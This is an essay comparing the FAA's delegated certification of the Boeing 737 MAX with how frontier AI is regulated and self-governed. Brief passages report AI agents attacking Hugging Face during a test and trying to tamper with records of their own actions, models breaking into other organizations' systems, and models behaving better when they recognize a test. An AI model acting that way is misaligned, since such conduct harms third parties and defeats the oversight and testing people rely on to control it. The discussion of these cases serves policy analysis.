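The FAA had a legal standard that specified, among much else, how an airliner must handle close to a stall, and Boeing made MCAS more powerful because the MAX did not comply without it. No law sets requirements this specific for an AI model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system for AI modeled on the FAA's, in which the regulator would specify requirements for each model and the company would plan experiments to show that the model meets them. It lists writing those requirements and designing reliable experiments among the major challenges, and AI lacks a standard partly because nobody yet knows what one should contain.

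The FAA could also withhold certification, and no airline could carry passengers on the MAX until the agency had approved the design. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is a disclosure statement required in New York. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current statement on file. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but it need not mention the safety of any model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

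Boeing's authorized representatives had duties to the government, and the FAA could act when they neglected those duties, as it did before the $12 million settlement of 2015. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer work only for their companies. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but lawmakers removed contractors from that protection, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A right to speak up is weaker than a duty to do so, and even the representatives' duty was too weak to get the 2012 simulator result to the FAA.

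Federal law also lets the FAA take back any authority it has delegated. In November 2019 it took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. No government gave AI companies the authority to judge their own models, so none can withdraw it. The lack of this power may matter less than it seems, because the FAA could not have taken over all of Boeing's certification work with about 45 people in its Boeing office. CAISI, the federal testing center, would also have too few people to take over OpenAI's evaluation of its own models.

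Finally, the FAA could ground the fleet, and did so three days after the second crash. No American agency has a general power to order a dangerous model off the market. The administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, which exist for other purposes.

Several proposals would create such a power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident and would penalize companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. The bill might not have applied to that attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, because it covers only incidents that occur outside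 structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarizes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would need a federal judge's order. The FAA did not need a judge's permission to ground the MAX. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making this power hard to use. It also has some reason to want a judge involved, since the government had already designated it a security risk after it turned down the Pentagon.

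### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the European Union, California and New York do not require a company to get approval before it releases a frontier model. All three do impose duties, and the EU can act against a model after release.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself and requesting that a company restrict, withdraw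 or recall a model. A company that refuses can face a fine.

California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Both laws put their main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. They must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

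| | EU AI Act | California SB-53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who writes the safety standard | The law sets general duties; a voluntary code adds detail | The company | The company |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
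| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |
| Power to have a model withdrawn | Yes | No | No |

A fine of three percent of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $2 billion, whereas California's maximum is $1 million. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million before passing the bill.

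Under the state laws, a good deal also depends on the company's own labels. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a company to publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. That would forbid a delay like Google's three weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the model were large enough. But giving outsiders a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment under the law, and Google had called that launch experimental.

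The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody at Hugging Face, so their attack would probably have been reportable only under the remaining category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents did try to tamper with records of their own actions, so the attack may have qualified, but OpenAI would have made that judgment first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but shortens the deadline.

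New York may turn out to be the stricter state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The act does not let reviewers reject a poor framework, though they can embarrass the company that submitted it.

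There is no comparable federal law. The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September imposes no penalties and creates no government certification (National Law Review). Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed federal charters for AI companies and required approval before high-risk systems are released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Another Democratic bill would require a permit to work on advanced AI at all (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). Senate negotiators also want the federal government to be able to block models, in a draft that would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

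Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but a Republican president can veto the bills they pass. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

### Whether AI is worse off than Boeing was

Critics expect an AI company's checks to be even less reliable than Boeing's, because the company has no standard to meet and no delegated authority that a government could withdraw.

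The point about standards is weaker now than it was in 2025, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a lawsuit from California's attorney general, who enforces SB-53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). But the developer can still amend the framework. It has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so the new rules could apply for a month before anyone outside the company knows about them. Boeing, by contrast, had to persuade the FAA that a rule should not apply to the MAX.

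A more serious objection is that the FAA had all these powers and approved the MAX anyway. It could have taken back authority from Boeing's representatives but gave them more of the work. After the first crash, it estimated that the flaw would cause 15 more crashes and let the aircraft keep flying. Judging by the MAX alone, someone could reasonably think that a regulator's powers do little good before a disaster.

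The FAA's power to ground aircraft was valuable after the second 737 MAX crash. The agency kept nearly 400 aircraft out of service for 20 months and did not let them fly again until Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors. If the planes had kept flying normally without a fix, and half of all crews had reacted too slowly, as one of the two pilots did in Boeing's simulator test, the FAA's method implies about three more crashes in that time. The estimate is rough, but two crashes in five months suggest that the risk was at least that high.

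Medicine offers better evidence that a regulator can prevent a disaster by withholding approval. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company that sold the poisonous sulfanilamide medicine in 1937 had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, and that the law did not require any other checks. By 1960 a company had to submit evidence of safety before it could sell a new drug. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. It caused 17 abnormal births in the United States and thousands abroad.

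Kelsey thought the company's evidence was inadequate and worried about nerve damage, but she had not predicted the birth defects. Her example weakens the argument that government can't usefully approve AI models until it knows exactly what to test for, because a regulator could refuse a model if the company made a poor case for its safety. The regulator would still need someone like Kelsey, and at the FAA, managers overruled the people who tried to do the same.

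Critics are right that a certifying regulator for frontier AI would be valuable, but the Boeing 737 MAX's approval doesn't show this. The MAX is much better evidence for giving regulators the power to stop a product that has already gone wrong. Only the EU explicitly has that power over AI models, and it has had it for about four months.

### Whether Boeing is the wrong comparison

The opposite view is that the MAX was dangerous partly because it carried a government certificate. Passengers, airlines and foreign regulators trusted the FAA's approval, which relied heavily on Boeing's own findings. When an AI company tests its own model and calls it safe, nobody is misled into thinking the government has checked it. On this view, the absence of a regulator keeps customers alert and leaves the maker fully responsible.

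No AI model has anything as reassuring as a type certificate, but the government already provides some weaker reassurance. CAISI tests models but no longer publishes its assessments, so a company can truthfully tell customers that the government tested its model, and the customers may not learn what the government concluded. New York will publish a list of developers that have filed their disclosure statements, and some readers will probably take it for a list of approved companies. The White House accord may have a similar effect, because the president signed it alongside the companies.

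Governments have still delegated some authority to AI companies. California enforces safety rules that companies write for themselves, and New York will do the same from January. In that respect the two states delegate more than the FAA did, since Boeing did not write the regulations. Such laws also give companies a reason to write vague rules, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise to delay a model under specified conditions, but it is almost impossible to show that it broke a promise to consider a delay.

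### Liability as a substitute for approval

The defenders' best argument is that if a model causes harm, its maker can't point to a government certificate, and fear of being sued may make the company careful.

However, delegated certification did not relieve Boeing of liability. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. The same year it accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in the Ethiopian crash. The government did have protection, because the Supreme Court had ruled in a 1984 case involving Varig Airlines that people could not sue the FAA for failing to check particular parts of an aircraft before certifying it. Boeing therefore had much the same reason to be careful that AI companies have, but this did not prevent the crash.

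Kierans and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law. American courts often consider an industry's customs and standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, but custom isn't decisive. In 1932 a court found a tugboat negligently equipped because it had no working radio receiver, even though tugs commonly sailed without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo the tug lost. By the same reasoning, a court could ask why an AI developer skipped an inexpensive precaution in NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*.

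This argument is sound but limited, and it creates a problem for the clauses about competitors in companies' frameworks. If common practice does not excuse a careless tug owner, a developer can't count on being excused because its rivals released equally dangerous models. A developer's own framework could also become evidence against it by showing that the developer knew about a risk and had thought of a way to reduce it. The RAISE Act gives individuals no new right to sue over violations, but it leaves their existing rights unchanged.

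A voluntary standard can be evidence of reasonable care, but it is much weaker than a binding rule. A jury can consider the standard and decide that a sensible company would have done something else. American courts also don't usually treat a company's breach of its own internal rules as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards.

A negligence case also needs a victim who can trace their harm to the defendant's carelessness. Hugging Face would be in a good position to sue, because it can identify the intruder and describe the damage. Someone infected by an engineered virus might never learn which model had helped to design it, and the developer would argue that the criminal was to blame. Courts can award damages for a small disaster, but no developer could pay for the worst ones that frameworks are meant to prevent. Once the possible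 damage exceeds everything a company owns, liability gives the company no further reason to be careful as the possible damage grows.

Kierans and colleagues point out this problem in nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability but does not limit the harm an accident could cause. Although they argue that voluntary standards have legal force, they don't propose to leave AI safety to the courts. They suggest that a federal body certify companies that document their risk management well, and that a limit on liability could persuade companies to take part.

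### Licensing private verifiers would create a delegation

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar system run by private bodies instead of a federal one. Government would authorize and supervise several competing bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, people could not sue the developer in tort when customers misused its models. Ball wrote the paper while he was a fellow at Fathom. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, now supports government-licensed verifiers.

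Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition would show which methods of oversight work. He also thinks it makes more sense to oversee companies than individual models, because companies update their models almost weekly. These are good reasons to avoid copying the FAA's type certificate. But his scheme would remove every difference that makes Boeing look like the wrong comparison. A private body would judge safety under authority delegated by the government, its certificate would reassure the public, and the maker would no longer bear all the liability.

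Unlike Boeing's representatives, the verifier's staff would not work for the company they were checking. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one, as happened with the credit rating agencies. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would depend on a government that could recognize a bad verifier. The FAA could not independently assess MCAS, even though it had the legal power to demand whatever it needed. A government that licensed AI verifiers without the expertise to check their work would repeat the FAA's mistake, and people harmed by a certified model might also have lost the right to sue its maker.

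## Other limits of the comparison

Critics cite the 737 MAX, the Therac-25 and the Macondo well because all three ended in disaster. Such cases can show how a maker's own checks fail, but not how often. Many safe aircraft probably also had rushed schedules and overruled engineers. Even on the MAX, FAA managers overruled at least 18 officials about the rudder cable, which has not caused a crash.

Barkett and colleagues accept the same limit for their own three disasters. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same kind of drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Drift therefore isn't peculiar to one industry, but researchers presumably look for it where they expect to find it. The theory is also hard to disprove, because its full evidence exists only after a disaster, and a proponent can always say that a company without one may still have one later.

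### Aviation's record under delegation

The US government has delegated safety work for almost as long as it has regulated flying. According to the FAA's chronology, the government appointed 50 private doctors as medical examiners in 1927 and the first engineering representatives in 1940. In 1956 it began delegating to manufacturers as organizations, so this kind of delegation was more than 50 years old when the ODA program took over. The table lists the main steps alongside accident rates for American airlines from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

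| Year | Fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown | Main delegation steps since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.504 | Engineers and factory inspectors (1940), manufacturers (1956) |
| 1970 | 0.298 | Companies that modify aircraft (1965), more work for factory inspectors (1969) |
| 1980 | 0.034 | Repair companies (1978), more work for factory inspectors (1979) |
| 1990 | 0.121 | Airworthiness representatives (1983) |
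| 2000 | 0.040 | None listed |
| 2010 | 0.013 | ODA replaces the earlier schemes for organizations (2009) |

The rate for a single year can mislead, since there was one fatal accident in 1980 and seven in 1985. But over 50 years the rate fell by more than 99% while delegation grew. At a 1973 congressional hearing, Representative Jack Brooks made the critics' complaint, saying that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board told the same hearing that the problems he had seen generally came from how the FAA carried out delegation, rather than from the idea itself.

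Some critics of the FAA's recent practice also credit the system. When the FAA's unions objected to further delegation in 2017, they asked why the agency would change "a system that has produced the safest time in aviation history", according to *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* (2019). Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities review of the MAX, said that certification must improve but he did not think the system was broken (Negroni, *A Lesson For Boeing & the FAA*, 2019).

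Accident rates are a poor measure of certification because they also depend on pilots, weather, maintenance and airports. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), lists tail strikes, landing gear problems, runway excursions and ground damage as the most common accidents of 2025, and many of these have little to do with who approved the design. The American figures also leave out the MAX crashes because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines, so anyone who judged Boeing's certification by those figures would have seen nothing wrong. On August 2, 2018, 88 days before the Lion Air crash, the FAA credited its own approach to oversight for a 95% fall in the US fatality rate over 20 years (*Out Front on Airline Safety*).

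Worldwide figures, which include the MAX crashes, show a 60% lower rate of fatal jet accidents in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). The two MAX crashes were among the later decade's 31 fatal accidents but caused 346 of its 1,115 deaths on board, or 31%. Boeing leaves out the 2025 Air India crash, whose cause was still undetermined, and adding its 241 deaths would reduce the MAX's share to about a quarter. So flying became safer on average under delegation, but one badly certified design caused a large share of the deaths. The average accident rate matters less for frontier AI, because companies wrote their frameworks mainly to prevent rare catastrophes.

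Aviation also became safer by learning from crashes. The worldwide rate fell from more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, to fewer than five by 1969, according to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. AI is a young technology too, but Barkett and colleagues doubt that people can learn from its failures in the same way. A large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from, or too hard to understand for anyone to draw the right lesson.

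### Voluntary bodies that seem to have worked

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) make a more hopeful comparison in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They argue that industry groups have been key to safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that similar groups could do important work in AI.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team began in 1997 with the goal of cutting the risk of death in American commercial flying by 80% within ten years. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* says that the team cut the risk by 83% by carrying out its most promising measures. A document published by NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, gives the same figure but also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. The second account is more believable, since the team's work wasn't the only change. Still, the team had set a numerical goal in advance that outsiders could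 check.

The aviation team's commitments were voluntary, but its members included government agencies. A presentation on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, lists the FAA and NASA as members alongside Boeing, Airbus and a pilots' union. The companies also had to obey the FAA's rules whatever the team decided. The Frontier Model Forum includes every major frontier AI company except xAI, but according to Lawfare, it has no legal authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. The aviation team also had no mandatory membership, so the Forum's lack of government oversight is probably the more important gap.

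American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants. Reddy, who writes a newsletter, thinks shared liability gave the operators a reason to police each other, because a serious accident at one plant would cost them all money. AI companies have no such arrangement. They also compete directly for customers, whereas most American utilities at the time had regional monopolies and could tell each other about their mistakes without helping a rival.

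### What a fair test would need

Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for the rest. This is better evidence than a list of disasters, because it covers two groups in the same year and includes the flights that went well. But careful airlines may be more likely to sign up for the audit. In the same figures, African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines 0.16, so differences in wealth, aircraft and airports could also easily account for the gap between the two groups.

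A fair test of delegation would compare similar designs, some approved by the regulator's staff and some by the maker's, and would count the sound approvals along with the faulty ones. American jets don't allow this comparison because delegation began before the first jet airliner. Researchers could instead compare parts of the same aircraft, but the FAA meant to delegate the safer work, so the delegated parts should have fewer faults even if the delegates are worse at finding them. Researchers would have to compare parts of similar novelty and danger, or persuade the FAA to choose at random which parts to delegate.

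Crashes are also too rare to settle the question. Even if company engineers missed a fatal flaw in 10% of designs and government engineers in only 5%, researchers would need about 435 designs reviewed by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Boeing's summary covers fewer than 50 types and families of jet since 1959. A realistic test would have to count smaller failures, such as the faults that the FAA orders airlines to correct after an aircraft has entered service.

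Until somebody does this, we can't tell from the crashes or the safety record whether delegation makes products more dangerous. The disasters show that delegation can fail badly. Critics sometimes claim more than that, but the weaker claim is still worth acting on when a single failure could do great harm.

### How AI models differ from aircraft

Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic aircraft failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI companies have no equivalent numerical target. This strengthens the critics' warning, because nobody can show that a company exceeded an acceptable failure rate if it hasn't set one.

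But the target protects passengers less than it seems to. Engineers apply it only after they have classified the severity of a failure, and Boeing's low rating for MCAS kept the strictest target from applying. The target also doesn't cover programming errors, since these don't occur at random. For software, regulators instead require more rigorous development and testing as the possible consequences of an error get worse.

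A numerical target would be even harder to set for AI. Whether a model helps somebody make a weapon depends partly on that person, who can keep trying new approaches. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

Investigators can also trace physical failures more easily. Barkett and colleagues point out that engineers could inspect a booster seal and measure its erosion, whereas AI failures are more diffuse and it is often unclear whether odd behavior is a problem at all. They think this heightens the concern, since people can't correct problems they can't see. They are right that this makes failures harder to repair. Once the hospital in Texas could reproduce the Therac-25's error, AECL could find and change the faulty code, but no particular line of code caused OpenAI's agents to attack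 Hugging Face.

The same difference makes Barkett and colleagues' explanation fit less well. An organization can treat a departure from a norm as normal only if it has a norm, and AI has few settled ones. Barkett and colleagues reply that what would count as deviant in a mature industry becomes the standard in a new one. That may be true, but it describes low standards, which are a different problem from standards that have slipped.

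The critics' warning is weakest where a company can correct its mistakes quickly. Airlines had to ground the MAX for 20 months while Boeing fixed MCAS, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or change it for every user at once. That helps only after someone notices the problem, and Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. The ability to fix a model later could also tempt a company to release it early.

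None of this applies when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can keep a copy and run it, and the company can't patch or withdraw those copies. In this respect open models are riskier than aircraft, because the FAA could order every American airline to stop flying the MAX. Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, each requiring positive evidence of safety, and giving the power to stop a release to people independent of those who want to ship. Publishing the weights skips the later stages, so the evidence would have to be much stronger at the start.

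Finally, an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test, as Anthropic concedes in its August *Risk Report*, whereas an aircraft flies the same with or without an inspector on board. This difference greatly strengthens the warning, because a company could test carefully, with no deadline, and still get the wrong answer.

A product can behave differently during a test without having intentions. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. University researchers helped expose it by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model might learn similar behavior without anyone at the company intending it. Independent testing may help less in that case, because a model that can recognize a test could mislead an outside tester as easily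 as its maker.

### Companies that already worry about drift

Barkett and colleagues concede that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a comparable stage. The big companies employ large safety teams, and for some of them talking about danger is part of their commercial identity. Barkett and colleagues answer that awareness doesn't prevent drift if the organization that causes it stays the same, though they admit that this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically".

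NASA's later history supports them. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew of seven, after a piece of foam from the fuel tank damaged the wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators found that many of the organizational weaknesses behind the *Challenger* accident had returned, although NASA had had 17 years to learn from it and Vaughan had published her book on it in 1996.

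Awareness might still reduce the harm. It may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic admitted their mistakes in 2026 more quickly than AECL admitted its own, though they were also under much more public scrutiny.

### The market case for self-certification

After the MAX crashes, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, questioned critics' assumption that a product needs an official check. It argued that people accept different amounts of risk and that markets can serve all of them, because one company can sell a product with evidence of safety and another can sell one without it. Private organizations that test products, such as Underwriters Laboratories, can provide the evidence.

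Cato thinks companies often welcome regulation because it spares them from competing on safety. If buyers assume the government has approved everything on sale, a company gains little by being safer than its rivals. After people discovered lead paint on toys imported from China, suppliers asked for more regulation instead of advertising safer toys at a higher price. Cato also thinks regulators will demand more safety than the public would pay for, because they face scrutiny only when something goes wrong, but the FAA approved the MAX despite that pressure.

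Private certification has worked on a small scale in aviation. Negroni describes how insurers, who had to pay for crashes, asked Underwriters Laboratories to write aircraft standards and certify aircraft. The organization employed 33 inspectors between 1921 and 1925. It stopped certifying aircraft because people expected flying to become a large international business that needed government involvement.

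Checking everything would also cost the government a lot. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told Congress that taking back the delegated work would require $1.8 billion more and 10,000 more staff. He was defending the program, so the estimate may be high, but even half that increase would be large.

Cato does not defend the arrangement at Boeing, because it thinks delegation gives companies something close to a free market without the scrutiny they would face if everyone knew the government wasn't checking. Its argument therefore favors self-certification in the strict sense, which voluntary AI frameworks most resemble.

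But the market works this way only if buyers understand the risk and bear it themselves. Boeing's buyers were airlines that wanted cheap pilot training, and they rewarded Boeing for promising it. The passengers who died had probably never heard of MCAS. With AI, the victims may not be customers at all, just as Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. The market argument is convincing for a model that writes poor code, since customers will notice and can switch. It is much weaker for engineered viruses and cyberattacks, which could harm people who never chose to use the model.

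## Whether reforms restored independent oversight

In December 2020, 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Congress had earlier encouraged the FAA to delegate work to manufacturers' employees (Elias 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The new law kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Its results are the most direct evidence on whether a government can repair delegated certification after it fails, which matters for proposals to license private AI verifiers.

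### What Congress changed

Before the act, Boeing appointed its own authorized representatives. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the FAA must approve anyone chosen since January 1, 2022 before they can join the ODA unit of a company that designs aircraft. The company still picks the candidate and applies for approval. The FAA has 30 days to decide, and it can withdraw its approval later for any reason it considers appropriate. The representative can appeal to the agency but not to a court. Congress also barred the FAA from delegating these approvals back to the companies.

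The FAA can therefore veto an unqualified engineer, but it can't appoint a stubborn one whom Boeing passed over. The law's minimum qualifications cover technical skill, good character and a clean recent enforcement record, but not independence from the managers who run the production schedule. Congress authorized $3 million a year for the work. If Boeing still has about 1,500 representatives, that comes to $2,000 for each, with nothing left for other manufacturers.

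Congress also made it unlawful for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a representative's work, and violations can bring civil penalties. The U.S. Code defines interference as blatant behavior, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the representative improperly. The definition also includes other duties that conflict with the representative's work for the FAA. That covers the dual role that representatives complained about in Boeing's 2016 survey, but a manager could still set an exhausting schedule without threatening anyone.

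A representative who experiences interference must report it to an office inside the company. That office investigates the complaint and then sends its findings to the FAA.

A provision on pilot training more directly addresses what went wrong with the MAX. The FAA must now independently review any training a manufacturer proposes for a new airliner, and the law restricts what the manufacturer can promise or advertise about training before the FAA has set the requirements. The provision targets claims like Boeing's early promise that MAX pilots would not need a simulator course.

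Congress told the FAA to require anyone modifying an approved airliner to list the new systems and intended changes in a single document at the start. The requirement, recorded in a note to the U.S. Code, covers only changes known at that time. It would have made MCAS harder to overlook in 2012, but it would not have revealed the more powerful version that Boeing approved four years later.

The FAA has since tried to cover later design changes too. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, a change now counts as "major" if it would have an appreciable effect on an airliner's airworthiness. The agency has also given manufacturers more guidance on identifying safety-critical information. Someone still has to judge whether an effect is appreciable, and the manufacturer will usually be the first to have enough information to do so.

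### Complaints about pressure

The FAA told companies how to report interference in September 2022, about 20 months after the act became law. It was then slow to resolve the reports, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. Of the 34 allegations of undue pressure reported by Boeing that the auditors reviewed, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average.

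At first Boeing took almost six months to tell the FAA about an allegation. After it updated its manual in June 2023, it did so within seven days, but it still left out details the FAA needed to accept or reject the company's conclusions. The FAA had to request them in writing and wait. In September 2023 the agency added a second layer of review to make its decisions more consistent, which lengthened its deadline from 30 days to 75.

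Thirty-four allegations are few compared with the roughly 200 representatives who described undue pressure in the 2016 survey. The figures cover different work and years, and the law may have made managers more careful. But a representative whose colleague had waited more than a year for an answer would have had little reason to file a complaint.

### The first attempt to return authority

In November 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each new MAX needed before delivery, and allowed only its own employees to issue it. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of production defects.

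The FAA took back only the last check on each finished aircraft, although news reports often described this as taking back certification from Boeing. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. MCAS was part of the approved design, so a flawless final inspection would have confirmed that the faulty system was correctly installed. Boeing's representatives kept their authority over designs, the area in which they and the FAA had failed.

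Final inspection was probably easier for the FAA to take back than the design work, because it required inspectors, while the design work would have required more engineers than the agency had. According to the blog View from the Wing, the FAA promised in 2019 to keep doing the inspections until Boeing had "fully functional quality control and verification processes".

In August 2023, FAA officials began a request to return this authority to Boeing for both the 737 and the 787. The official who drafted it thought quality had been steadily improving. But the inspector general's auditors analyzed that official's 737 data and found that the average number of issues per inspection rose by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or nearly three more issues per aircraft. For the 787, the FAA had carried out only three inspections, too few to show a trend. When the auditors asked for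 the FAA's criteria for returning authority, officials said that criteria existed but could not produce them.

The officials had based their request on improvement, but their own data did not show any. The rising count does not prove that Boeing's work was getting worse, because the inspectors may have become more thorough. The officials also didn't know about the open investigations into undue pressure. FAA managers thought that Boeing's representatives were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, because the certificate is the last step before the company can deliver an aircraft.

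### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, before senior officials had approved the request, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening some versions of the aircraft use as an exit. Boeing had delivered that plane about two months earlier.

Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the door plug to replace damaged rivets, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report. A photograph taken after the repair shows the plug closed, with bolts missing in three visible places. Boeing's chief financial officer later admitted that for years the company had "prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory over getting it done right".

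View from the Wing points out that the FAA was issuing the certificates itself when Boeing delivered this aircraft, so the blowout was not simply another failure of delegated certification. FAA inspectors were the last to check the aircraft and did not catch the missing bolts. The cabin wall presumably hid the plug by then, so an inspector would have had to be on the factory floor at the right time to see the mistake.

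According to DOT OIG, the FAA audited Boeing's 737 and 787 plants and suppliers more than 300 times over three years, when its policy required only 54 audits. But final assembly of the two aircraft involves more than 6,800 processes. If each audit had covered a different process, 300 audits would have covered less than 5% of them.

Inspectors also chose what to check partly based on their own experience. They rarely made unannounced visits or worked outside the first shift on weekdays, and Boeing could move a task to another time without telling them. The FAA's database recorded the processes they checked only when they found a problem, so the agency couldn't tell which parts of the factory nobody had examined.

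Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 plant produced the most rework. FAA inspectors did not ask for this data when they assessed the plant's risks, and no rule required them to. The FAA had the authority to demand such information but was not in the habit of doing so. The auditors found a similar gap in the inspections that show whether a supplier can make a part to the approved design. Of seven 787 fuselage sections they examined, only one had a complete inspection of this kind, and it was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. Another supplier did not do the inspection until the 534th section it made.

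Boeing disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases in which it broke the rules during those three years, and the FAA initiated the rest. A company can avoid a fine if it promptly reports an inadvertent violation and fixes it. This arrangement is sensible because it reveals hundreds of problems that the FAA might never have found, but it also means the FAA learned about problems at the factory mostly from Boeing.

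After the blowout, the FAA grounded some of the MAX fleet for inspections, gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan and barred it from expanding 737 production until quality improved. In a special audit, the FAA also recorded 23 examples of employees who had not followed procedures or lacked the necessary skill, according to a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). These measures were quick and costly for Boeing, but, as with the MAX crashes, the FAA used its strongest powers only after a failure in flight.

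### Safety management on paper

The expert panel on Boeing's safety culture issued its report seven weeks after the blowout and more than three years after the 2020 act. Congress had required the FAA to convene the panel within 30 days of the act, according to the U.S. Code's *Chapter 447*. The panel made 15 findings and 31 recommendations about Boeing's safety culture, its safety management system and the FAA's ability to oversee that system, according to DOT OIG.

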